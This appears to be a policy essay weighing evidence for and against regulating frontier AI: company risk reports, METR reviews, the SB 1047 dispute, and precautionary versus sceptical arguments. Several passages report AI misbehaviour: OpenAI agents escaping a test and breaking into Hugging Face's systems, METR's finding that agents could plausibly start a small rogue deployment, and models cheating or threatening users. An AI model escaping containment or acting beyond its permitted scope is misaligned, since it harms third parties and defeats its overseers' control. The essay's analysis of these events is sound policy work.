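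In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and although it suspected that this was too high, it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold.

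This doesn't prove that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, since "not yet by a factor of 2" was consistent with its best estimate. But readers of the public version could not tell how close the estimate was to the threshold. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks METR's report shows that it already has. US law makes companies liable for seriously misleading statements in such filings, so legislators should compare what a company tells investors with what it tells legislators.

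METR is funded by donations and refuses payment for its evaluations, but it still has an incentive to keep companies inviting it to evaluate their models. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

### Who puts evidence before US agencies

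If companies hold most of the evidence, we might expect them to overwhelm regulators with it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using responses to 40 requests for public comment about AI from ten US federal agencies. They collected 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing short ones, duplicates and mass campaigns. They then used AI models to extract all the sources the comments cited and help classify them, and checked samples by hand.

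Businesses submitted the most comments (709) but cited sources less often than any other kind of organisation. Universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources in comments of equal length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses, so companies may be leaving the formal argument to the associations that represent them.

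Businesses were no more likely than others to cite their own work. Of the 779 commenters in that analysis, 55.8% cited their own work at least once, and 38 accounted for more than half of all self-citations. These 38 included 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities. When businesses cited their own research, though, 64% of the citations were to preprints, which had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

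Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea that industry controls regulators by flooding them with information. They also say the thin citations conflict with companies' calls for "evidence-based policymaking". However, the study counts any company that commented as "business", and most are not frontier developers. It doesn't cover private lobbying or testimony to Congress, and a citation count doesn't measure the quality of the sources. A company also can't cite data it has never published, so the study is consistent with developers keeping their most important evidence to themselves.

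### Ways to get at the evidence

Evaluators inside companies can see results from unreleased models and compare a company's public statements with its private ones. They can also find plain mistakes, as METR (2026) did when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, and said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. However, companies currently choose which evaluators to admit and what those evaluators may publish. A law could give evaluators a right of access and let them send their full findings to a regulator in confidence. Governments would still have to find enough people who understand AI research and don't hope to work for the companies they inspect.

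Government testing before release answers the narrower question of what a particular model can do. A state institute can test a model with its safeguards off, as the UK's did on its cyber ranges, and it does not depend on the developer's account of the results. But it may have very little time. METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1, far less than the eight weeks that participants spent in the biology trial. If the law requires testing only before release, a company can use a model internally for months before anyone else examines it. Testing before wide internal use would close that gap, but it would delay research and give officials access to very valuable models.

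Protecting whistleblowers could reveal information that a company leaves out of its reports. An employee who had read both versions of Anthropic's August report, for instance, could have told a regulator how they differed. Such protection costs little and doesn't require officials to know in advance what to ask. But it is unsystematic, because it depends on someone noticing a problem and being willing to risk their career. One employee may also know only part of what is happening at the company. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI was speeding up their work, so an honest whistleblower could easily have given a figure that was far too high or too low.

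Mandatory disclosure with common definitions would make figures such as OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26% comparable. A regulator could require every frontier developer to report, each quarter, when its staff began using each new model and how often agents completed delegated tasks of a given length. Companies would then have a reason to improve their figures without improving the work, for example by delegating easier tasks, so someone would need to audit the records. Where publication would help rivals, the regulator could keep the figures confidential, but holding them would make the regulator a target for spies.

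Legislatures can also use powers they already have. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for documents such as the full METR report. A subpoena can bypass a company's redactions, but it produces a single batch of documents, and much of this evidence is hard to interpret. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with it and could question the researchers who had produced it, but still did not all agree on what it meant.

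## The argument that AI is not yet capable enough to regulate

Someone can accept that AI agents now break into test networks and speed up research at leading companies, and still think it is too early to regulate them. The argument is that a rule imposes burdens from the day it takes effect and governments seldom repeal one, while its benefit depends on a danger that people have predicted for years and that has not arrived. Legislators who act now have to guess what the danger will look like, so they will probably guard against the wrong thing, and the biggest companies will help write the law. They will know more if they wait, and in the meantime the police and the courts can deal with anyone who uses AI to commit a crime.

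Almost none of this argument is about what AI can't do, and some people who make it expect AI to become extremely powerful. Dean Ball, who drafted a transparency statute in 2025, thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years. He is also one of the best-known sceptics of AI regulation, according to the introduction to an interview by Robert Wiblin. In *Compounding Intelligence*, Qureshi (2024) argued that people could extrapolate the abilities of future models "with a surprising degree of accuracy", and also warned against premature rules.

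### Five claims with one name

"AI is not capable enough to regulate" can mean at least five things, and different evidence counts against each.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI systems lack the dangerous ability. | A system does the dangerous task in a realistic test. |
| They may have the ability, but nobody has seen serious harm. | Victims and losses that investigators can trace to AI. |
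| Nobody can estimate what future systems will be able to do. | A record of forecasts that came close. |
| Existing law is enough. | A harmful event that existing law does not prevent, punish or bring to light. |
| Rules written now will be badly designed. | A draft that avoids the fault in question. |

Only the claim that AI systems lack the ability is entirely about what they can do now, and a single new model can make it false. The other four claims could all be true of a system that outperforms every human expert.

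### The dispute over SB 1047

People made all five claims during the fight over California's SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Why California should lead on AI regulation*, an editorial in favour of the bill, developers of the most powerful models would have had to test them and put safeguards in place against grave harms, such as biological weapons, major cyberattacks or a shutdown of the power grid. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that failed to take reasonable care.

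Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models had caused mass casualties or helped create weapons, while discrimination and misinformation were already doing damage (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). This is the claim that nobody has seen serious harm. She also called the science of AI safety "still in its infancy", because developers had no standard tests to confirm that a model could cause critical harm. This resembles the claim that nobody can estimate future ability, but it also casts doubt on measurements of present models. Lofgren objected to the bill's design as well, predicting that companies would stop releasing open models if the law held them liable for other people's misuse. She did not say that AI was harmless, and she supported the bill's protection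 for whistleblowers.

Eight days later, Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their complaint that the bill was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks".

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, called SB 1047's requirements "premature" in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024). The Chamber named no ability that AI lacked, although "premature" sounds like a judgment about the technology, and it cited an estimate that generative AI would add at least $2.6 trillion a year to the economy. It objected that the bill would duplicate federal efforts and that open-source developers might be unable to comply. The first objection is close to the claim that existing law is enough, and the second is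 about the bill's design.

NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), which seven other groups also signed, made the plainest claim that AI lacked the ability to cause serious harm. The letter called the harms "theoretical" and quoted a summary of academic research saying that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and so pose no existential threat. This was an odd argument against SB 1047, even in 2024, because a criminal who asks a model for help with a weapon supplies the goal and the instructions, so the model can be useful without learning anything independently.

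Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve and wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He objected to the bill's design. It selected models by cost and computation, so it could miss a small specialised model that was just as dangerous, while holding a large system to strict standards even for basic functions. Newsom wanted a law that drew on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI capabilities. That request makes sense only if someone can estimate where capabilities are going, so Newsom rejected much of the opponents' argument even though he sided with them on the bill.

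Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies, set out the investors' case that December in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024). He argued that existing policies already apply to every new computer system, and that governments should depart from them only once they understand AI's marginal risk. He wrote that many people had called OpenAI's early model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet much stronger models had since been in use for years with "minimal effects on the threat landscape". Others had feared that deepfakes would skew the 2024 presidential election, but Casado knew of no meaningful example. His objections concerned harm and existing law, and he did not doubt AI's ability, writing that it could already diagnose better than doctors.

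Casado defines marginal risk more narrowly than usual, as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy. His example is the first worms that spread across the internet. If AI made ransom attacks on hospitals ten times as common, the marginal risk would be enormous in the usual sense, but it might be zero by Casado's definition because ransom attacks are an old kind of crime. A legislator who hears that AI adds no marginal risk should ask which meaning the speaker intends.

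### The argument in 2026

In July 2026, economists and AI researchers published "We Must Act Now", a statement urging preparation for AI's economic effects. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected that policymakers would be steering AI "before they have any idea what they're doing" (Axios, *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, 2026).

Cochrane opposes regulating AI pre-emptively, but not because he thinks it is weak. On the Cato Institute's podcast *AI: Must We Act Now?*, he said he hoped it would be one of the defining technologies of the age, like the steam engine. He argues that nobody can know the effects of a completely new technology in advance, that AI has barely shown up in the productivity or employment figures, and that governments can respond to problems as they appear. He points out that regulators did not tell Orville Wright how to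 set an aeroplane's flaps, whereas vague fears of nuclear power held it back for a generation. He also objects to licensing. If developers had to submit a model for approval, he expects that officials would start by asking it who won the 2020 election, and licensing would turn into censorship.

*We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (Basharzad, 2026), written for the Foundation for Economic Education, relies more heavily on the absence of harm. Basharzad wants governments to do nothing until there is "clear evidence of widespread economic harm", and cites a finding that entry-level jobs are growing fastest at firms that adopt AI aggressively. He says the effects the economists predicted should already be visible in the figures. But their statement was about what may happen over ten years, so one year without visible effects does not contradict it.

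The economist Tyler Cowen signed that statement in July. In October, he argued that AI could stay lightly regulated for now because American industries tend to end up overregulated, and there would be decades for excessive rules to accumulate. EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026) notes that he offered no data. The two positions don't really conflict, since the statement proposed no particular rule. Cowen's argument is about how governments behave over time, so it would apply equally to a much stronger or weaker technology.

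President Trump first denied that AI was dangerous, then objected to robust regulation of it. On 14 September, he dismissed fears that AI would destroy the world as a hoax and compared them to warnings about climate change, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he also presented himself as enough of a guardrail. Five days later, he promised to look for "BAD" uses of AI and deal with them through existing criminal and civil law. In early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Later that month, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Legislators can check whether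 existing law covers a particular harm, but they have no measurement against which to test the word "hoax".

Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, makes the fullest case for existing law. He sees AI as a tool with separate uses in medicine, defence, communications and other fields, so he would rely chiefly on the laws that already govern those uses, changed where necessary. He presents Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, as an unlikely ally of Trump on this point. Khan wrote that AI companies are not exempt from current law. But in the passage Lind quotes, she also said that governments "can and must pursue any new efforts" while enforcing it, so she does not go as far as he does in relying on existing law.

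The most developed version of the sceptical view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish what a model can do from what happens once people use it, and expect the large economic effects to take decades because organisations change slowly. They oppose restricting who can have powerful AI because they think restrictions would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power in a few companies. They prefer resilience, meaning measures that help society absorb harm from any source, such as better cyber defences. They also want governments to collect more evidence about how people use AI and how it fails. Someone who holds this view could oppose a licensing scheme but support incident reporting. The slow pace of organisational change is much less reassuring about harms that a few criminals can cause.

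AI companies no longer agree about regulation, if they ever did. Google opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Two years later, the head of Google DeepMind backed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, and The Irish Times' *'I told you so' will be too late* (2026) describes the leading figures in the industry as asking for one. Cochrane thinks they want protection from competition, since a company that has spent $100 billion on models and data centres has good reason to keep out rivals who could copy its ideas cheaply. The Los Angeles Times complained in 2024 that technology leaders welcome regulation in public and then lobby fiercely against specific proposals. To find out which companies sincerely support regulation, a committee could ask each to state in writing whether it supports or opposes a particular draft.

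### How the claims have held up

#### The dangerous ability is absent

In August 2024, a witness could fairly have said that no AI model could complete an expert-level hacking challenge. The UK AI Security Institute found none that could before April 2025. That statement is now badly out of date, since GPT-6.2 Astra took over the institute's hardest test network in all 12 attempts. The network had no defenders and the model had no cyber safeguards, so sceptics can still make the much narrower claim that nobody has shown the same success against a hospital network with defenders.

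The statement that language models can't acquire new skills has held up no better, at least as most people would understand it. An OpenAI model solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems in 2026. The statement could be defended if it means that models gain skills only through training that people arrange, but it would then not support the conclusion that the models are safe, because training has given them the skills anyway.

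The evidence is less conclusive for biology. The trial with 153 beginners found no clear benefit from mid-2025 models, and Anthropic still can't say with confidence whether its newer models give serious help to someone making a known weapon. A witness who says either that AI has this ability or that it lacks it is claiming more than the evidence shows.

#### Nobody has seen serious harm

The sceptics have a good point here. NetChoice and the other groups wrote in 2024 that nobody had used a general-purpose AI model to cause a mass-casualty event, and that was still true in December 2026. Epoch AI's count of cyber incidents has been flat since the release of Claude Fable 5. The wave of unemployment many people feared has not appeared.

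How reassuring this is depends on how often the harm would occur if the danger were real. Suppose a new model would lead to one catastrophic attack every five years on average. The chance of no attack in its first three months is

e^(−0.25/5) ≈ 0.95,

so three quiet months would be almost no evidence of safety. If the model would lead to an attack every month, the chance of three quiet months would be only about 5% (e⁻³), and a legislator could largely rule that out. The lack of harm so far is therefore strong evidence against predictions of immediate and frequent disaster, but not against rare ones.

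Most of the safe use has also been with weaker systems. By 2024, more than five years of experience had proved Casado right that GPT-2 did not deserve the alarm, but nobody has that much experience with a model that can take over a company network without help.

#### Nobody can estimate future ability

This is too strong for well-specified technical tasks. Ajeya Cotra underestimated how long a task AI agents would be able to complete by the end of 2026, but by less than three months of progress at the recent rate. A forecast like that is useful for a bill that takes effect in a year or two. Forecasts of AI's effects on society have a much worse record, and Cochrane mainly doubts those. He cites the poor quality of research on what climate change will do to the economy in 100 years.

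If nobody can know what AI will do, Cochrane cannot know that it will go well. He predicts that productivity will rise slowly, people will adapt, and our children and grandchildren will be much better off if the technology delivers what its developers promise. He may be right, but like the people he criticises, he is extrapolating, in his case from earlier inventions.

#### Existing law is enough

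Laws against fraud and computer crime cover most deliberate misuse of AI, and prosecutors don't need a new statute to charge someone who uses an agent to hold a hospital to ransom. Accidents are harder to cover because laws against hacking mostly punish people who break in on purpose. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, no person had decided to attack the company. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from LawAI, a group that studies AI law, notes recent assessments suggesting that American state laws may be poorly equipped for similar events.

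The incident also helps answer Cochrane and Basharzad, who both ask where the market failure is. A market failure occurs when, for example, someone who isn't party to a transaction bears its costs, as Hugging Face bore some of the costs of OpenAI's safety exercise. A lawsuit can correct this if the damage is modest. But a company worth $10 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can pay for a tenth of it at most, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Cochrane would still want proof that a regulator could do better, which is a fair demand but separate from whether a market failure exists.

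#### Rules written now will be badly designed

Later evidence supports Newsom's criticism of SB 1047. An open-weight model has since built working attacks on a web browser for about $1,000 each, and models can gain ability from extra computing at run time, which the bill's threshold did not count. Nobody can test the prediction that companies would have stopped releasing open models, because the bill never took effect.

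However, bad design is a reason to redraft a bill, and California did so. According to Broadband Breakfast, Newsom signed Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, and it took effect in January. The new law uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations that Newsom had criticised, but it mostly requires companies to publish and report information, so covering the wrong model does much less damage than it would have under SB 1047.

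Lofgren's complaint that the science was in its infancy is now only partly true. Evaluators can run a cyber attack from start to finish, and OpenAI used such evidence to conclude that one of its models had reached the most dangerous level in the company's framework. In biology, developers still don't have the test that Lofgren said was missing.

### When the standard moves

Sceptics often respond to a new result by saying that the test was unrepresentative, as they have with cyber tests. When models began to solve separate hacking puzzles, critics replied that a real attack has many steps. The UK institute then built its 32-step network and, when a model got through it, a harder one. Models have now taken over the harder network too, and the remaining objection is that nobody was monitoring the network during the test.

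These objections were all reasonable. Real attacks have many steps, and real companies have security staff. Evaluators could also tell from each objection what test to build next, and a model could have failed that test. It was fair to call SWE-bench Verified too generous once METR's review by project maintainers had provided evidence of this.

Someone might say that AI can't really hack because hacking takes understanding. If a model then takes over a network, they conclude that taking over that network didn't require understanding after all. No result could count against this view, so it can't help a committee decide. The committee can ask a witness, "What is the easiest test that would change your mind if a model passed it?" It should write down the answer, because the witness may testify again next year. It can also ask whether the witness accepted the same test as good evidence when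 models were failing it.

Even a sceptic whose objections are all fair should become less confident as the results come in. Suppose a witness is 90% sure that AI agents can't break into real companies. The witness thinks the test networks are easy, so an agent would have a 50% chance of taking one over even if it were useless against real companies, and a 90% chance if it were not. After agents take over three networks, the odds in favour of the witness's view fall from 9 to 1 to

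9 × (0.5/0.9)³ ≈ 1.5 to 1,

which is a probability of about 61%. If all three networks share a flaw, such as the lack of defenders, the results are not independent and the fall should be smaller. But a witness who is still 90% sure has given the tests no weight at all.

Warnings about AI can become untestable in the same way. The Los Angeles Times recalled that in spring 2023 over a thousand AI researchers and technology executives asked developers to stop work on the most advanced systems for six months, warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". Developers carried on, and there was no catastrophe in the following years. That doesn't refute the warning, because the phrase includes no date or event that would settle it. Someone who treats every incident as proof of danger and every quiet year as luck has the same problem as the sceptic who dismisses every test.

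Cowen has challenged people who worry about AI risk to make predictions that investors could act on. Yglesias (2026) replies in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that such people gave him mostly optimistic investment advice, including a tip to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that the advice paid off. This is some evidence for their forecasts of AI's growth but not for their warnings about its danger, since Nvidia's shares would also rise if AI became powerful and harmless.

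A better test of the alarm would use a harm that people can count, such as cyber incidents. Their number may have stayed flat because developers' safeguards are working. Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, so people who fear a wave of AI attacks should expect incidents to rise once those models can do what GPT-6.2 Astra does now. They could predict how large the rise will be and how many months it will take. If the number stayed flat for a year or two after open-weight models reached that level, safeguards could no longer explain it. Those who predicted the rise would then have to show that defenders had improved just as fast or accept that they had overestimated the danger.

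## The argument for regulating before a capability is demonstrated

Many people who want early rules accept much of the sceptics' account of the evidence. They agree that AI has not yet caused a mass-casualty event and that nobody knows which dangerous ability will come next. But they think a legislature that waits for proof will act too late. This is the precautionary argument, and it needs five premises:

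1. AI systems can gain a dangerous ability in less time than a legislature needs to pass a law.
2. Some of the harms that such an ability could cause are permanent.
3. Tests sometimes miss an ability that a system has.
4. A rule passed now would make those harms less likely.
5. It is better to bear the cost of an unnecessary rule than to risk those harms without one.

If AI can change faster than the law and cause permanent harm, and tests can miss dangerous capabilities, proof may come too late to be useful. But a rule adopted before then is justified only if it would work and its burdens would be acceptable even if the danger turned out not to exist.

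Whether the burden of regulating early is worth bearing is a value judgment, while the other premises are factual claims that evidence can support or undermine. Two people who agree on every probability may still disagree about whether the burden is worth bearing, because one cares more about preventing a disaster and the other about getting new medicines sooner. Their answers may also depend on the rule. Someone might be willing to make ten companies fill in unnecessary forms to reduce a small risk of a pandemic, but unwilling to ban their products for the same reason.

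AI hacking is good evidence that capabilities can advance faster than laws. No AI model completed the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level challenges before April 2025. California took 23 months from the introduction of SB 1047 to the day SB 53 took effect. If a legislature had waited for the first expert-level success and then moved at California's pace, its law would apply from March 2027, but models had taken over the institute's hardest test network by December 2026.

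Governments can sometimes act much faster. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with US export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials decided it had similar capabilities. But officials could use export controls only because Congress had passed the underlying law years earlier, so the episode also supports giving agencies general powers in advance.

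The premise about permanent harm holds for only some dangers. Nobody can recall an open-weight model or bring back the victims of a pandemic, but a company can usually compensate a customer for a payroll error. Supporters of early rules also tend to say little about whether a rule would work. A law that covers the wrong models imposes costs without preventing the harm, which was Governor Newsom's complaint about SB 1047.

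### Is the evidence biased?

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that legislators who rely only on existing evidence will systematically neglect certain dangers, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on their causes, so other researchers could not learn from them.

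Some harms are also harder to measure. Developers can train a chatbot not to insult an ethnic group and easily check the result, but the chatbot may still associate different groups with different ideas in ways that are harder to detect. There is also no data on harms that have never happened.

Researchers are another source of bias. Casper and colleagues note that most AI research comes from a few countries, and that Western debates about fairness tend to focus on race and gender. Researchers may therefore overlook problems in India, which has 22 official languages and a history of caste. Companies that regulation would affect also do much of the research. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

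These biases mostly hide risks, but other biases exaggerate them. An evaluator who catches a model cheating gets more attention than one who finds nothing, and a developer may want investors to think its model is alarmingly powerful. Casper and colleagues give legislators good reason to distrust an absence of evidence, but they do not estimate the net effect of these biases, so legislators cannot tell from their work how much danger has gone undetected.

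### Tobacco, ozone and the space shuttle

Industries have often called for more evidence to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues find this pattern in the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, drawing on *Merchants of Doubt*, a history by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. They also ask readers to match three quotations urging caution to their speakers: a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a physicist who opposed climate action in 1990, and Zoe Lofgren and her colleagues in their letter about SB 1047.

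The quotations sound alike, but people who ask for more evidence use much the same words whether or not the danger is real. Tobacco is also a poor parallel. The US surgeon general had concluded by 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, so the industry was disputing harm that had already happened. The AI disasters people fear most have not happened. The ozone layer is a closer parallel, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone detected it, and their prediction prompted others to look.

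The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. Casper and colleagues use this example to show how a good record can create false confidence. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because even if every launch had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, nine in a row would succeed about 39% of the time (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39). However, engineers had found damaged seals after earlier shuttle flights, and the night before the launch, managers overruled those who argued against it. The case therefore illustrates the need to get warnings to someone who can act on them more than the need to act without evidence.

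Critics can also object that writers choose such parallels after the outcomes are known. The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) cites geologists' fairly confident prediction that Mount St. Helens would erupt after more than a century of quiet. But in 1976, the authorities in Guadeloupe evacuated more than 70,000 people for months because scientists feared a major eruption of La Soufrière that never came. A few famous cases can show how an industry delays a rule, but measuring how often warnings come true would require a list of serious warnings compiled before their outcomes were known.

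### Using rules to produce evidence

Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because the less a government knows about a danger, the more it gains from making companies investigate and report. They compare this to food regulation, where a government needs evidence that an ingredient is harmful before banning it but can require nutrition labels without such evidence.

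Casper and colleagues list 15 regulatory goals of this kind. For example, developers would have to register frontier models even if they never release them, commission outside risk assessments, and document whether they can shut a system down. In February 2025, they judged that the United States and the United Kingdom each had only one of the 15 fully in place, a government AI institute. California's SB 53 has since added some others at state level, including incident reports.

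Companies might not create this evidence voluntarily. Lawyers commonly warn firms against putting their products' dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A developer that investigates a risk can therefore end up in a worse legal position than one that never looked. A law requiring every developer to investigate would remove that disadvantage.

Opponents worry that reporting duties will lead to heavier rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers. That is a fair defence of collecting information, but they are a little too confident about how governments work. An agency set up to read reports has staff and a budget, and it may look for more to do regardless of what the reports contain.

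### A middle position

Casper and colleagues were responding partly to a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors. Bommasani's group wrote that governments should have a high standard of evidence for the risks before adopting "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues found the article's proposals too vague. One proposed milestone was a taxonomy of AI risks, although other researchers had already published one.

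In July 2025, Bommasani's group, now 20 people, published a more specific version in *Science*. They want policy to draw on evidence and also to speed up its production. They point out that standards of evidence differ between fields. Health officials generally rely on randomised trials and observational data, while economic policymakers also accept theory and forecasts. Two witnesses who both demand "evidence-based" AI policy may therefore disagree about whether a trend in test scores counts as evidence.

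The group focuses on marginal risk and separates harms that are already occurring, such as scams and fake intimate images, from those with only partial evidence in 2025, such as AI-enabled biological attacks. It doesn't recommend waiting in the second case, and proposes incentives for testing before release, mandatory disclosure of safety practices, monitoring after release and legal protection for independent researchers, who may have to break a company's terms of service to test its models properly. It also recommends measures that would be useful even without AI and that sceptics who favour resilience could support, such as stronger cyber defences and controls on suppliers of biological materials.

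By then, the two groups wanted many of the same rules but still differed about training computation. Casper and colleagues defend using it to decide who must report, because a mistake would at worst create some extra paperwork. Bommasani's group warns against relying on it absolutely.

Casper and colleagues had also complained that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect, including Meta, World Labs and Databricks. A note added to the article in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name the companies. The *Science* article names several of them and cites Casper and colleagues when it acknowledges that people have misused calls for evidence. Readers should have had the disclosures from the start. Still, the group's proposals seem unlikely to be an attempt to protect AI companies from scrutiny,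 because the proposals would make those companies reveal more about their work.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma" and, in the 2026 edition of their report, trace it to two causes. Researchers do not understand AI models well enough to predict their behaviour reliably, and developers keep much of what they know private. Competition makes the dilemma worse, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. The people harmed by an AI system are also often not the ones who profit from it.

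Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy, and either side can cite the dilemma. The dilemma doesn't imply that acting too early and acting too late are equally likely or equally harmful. It is much less severe for a reporting rule, because the rule helps to supply the missing evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, recommends that policymakers establish reporting by frontier developers for this reason. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, argues that governments can't wait for definitive proof of every risk, but also can't justify broad restrictions with speculation alone.

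New evidence can make even a careful assessment outdated within months. Based on research published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control with no clear way for people to regain it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked another company. That was far from a permanent loss of control. But METR also concluded from its study of internal models in early 2026 that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. Bengio had already told Transformer in February that several concerns "were only theoretical until this year" (*Yoshua Bengio*).

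### Two appeals from July 2026

Two public letters from July 2026 are mainly about preparing for what AI might do later, though campaigners may cite them as evidence of what it can already do.

"We Must Act Now" appeared on 13 July with more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates. Two days later, Axios reported that the number was approaching 2,000. The signatories wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They made no claim about what existing systems can do. They asked economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" (MIT Stone Center, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Anton Korinek, an organiser on leave from his university to work at Anthropic, made the precautionary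 argument that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late" (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026).

"Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July, signed at launch by 1,134 AI company employees (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They came closer to a claim about present capability, writing that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". But this describes the companies' expectations and contains no measurement. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they wrote that the world lacks the tools to slow AI development deliberately and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them.

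That distinction let people with very different views sign. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a sceptic of AI regulation who now works at OpenAI. Ball doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for one. Nate Soares of MIRI, who fears that AI could wipe out humanity, complained that the letter played down the danger.

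Noahpinion finds three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that building the option to slow down is a good response. Only the first is about capability. OpenAI's later figures and METR's assessment of Anthropic indicate that AI is speeding up research, but by December it had not replaced the researchers.

The number of signatures adds little to this evidence. Mowshowitz reproduces a rough count in which about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's. Employees may know things that outsiders don't, but those who have seen the same internal results are not independent sources.

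### False alarms and other costs of precaution

If governments had to avoid every action that might cause serious harm, they couldn't regulate either. A stronger model might help criminals break into a hospital, but it might also help the hospital's staff find the weakness first, so delaying it could leave patients less safe. Supporters of precaution can reply that they would apply it only to severe, permanent harms, and would weigh the dangers of a rule against those of having none. But weighing them requires at least a rough idea of how likely the harm is. Casper and colleagues quote Narayanan and Kapoor's view that it is "not meaningful" to estimate the probability of a disaster from AI with general human-level abilities, because there are no past data. If they are right, nobody can justify a ban with a high estimate or dismiss the danger as negligible.

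False alarms also waste money and damage credibility. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly coherent paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so it published only a small version. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, and by then it had found no strong evidence of misuse. In 2024, the venture capitalist Martin Casado was still citing GPT-2 as a reason to distrust warnings about AI.

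OpenAI's delay in fully releasing GPT-2 imposed little burden. It lasted nine months, affected one model and gave the company time to look for misuse. The damage to credibility lasted longer, partly because many people remembered the claim as "too dangerous to release" and forgot how tentative the decision was. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will raise many false alarms about unlikely dangers. If the forecaster gives each of ten dangers a 10% chance, about nine will not occur. People who issue warnings can protect their credibility by stating how likely the harm is and by what date, so that others can check their record over many warnings.

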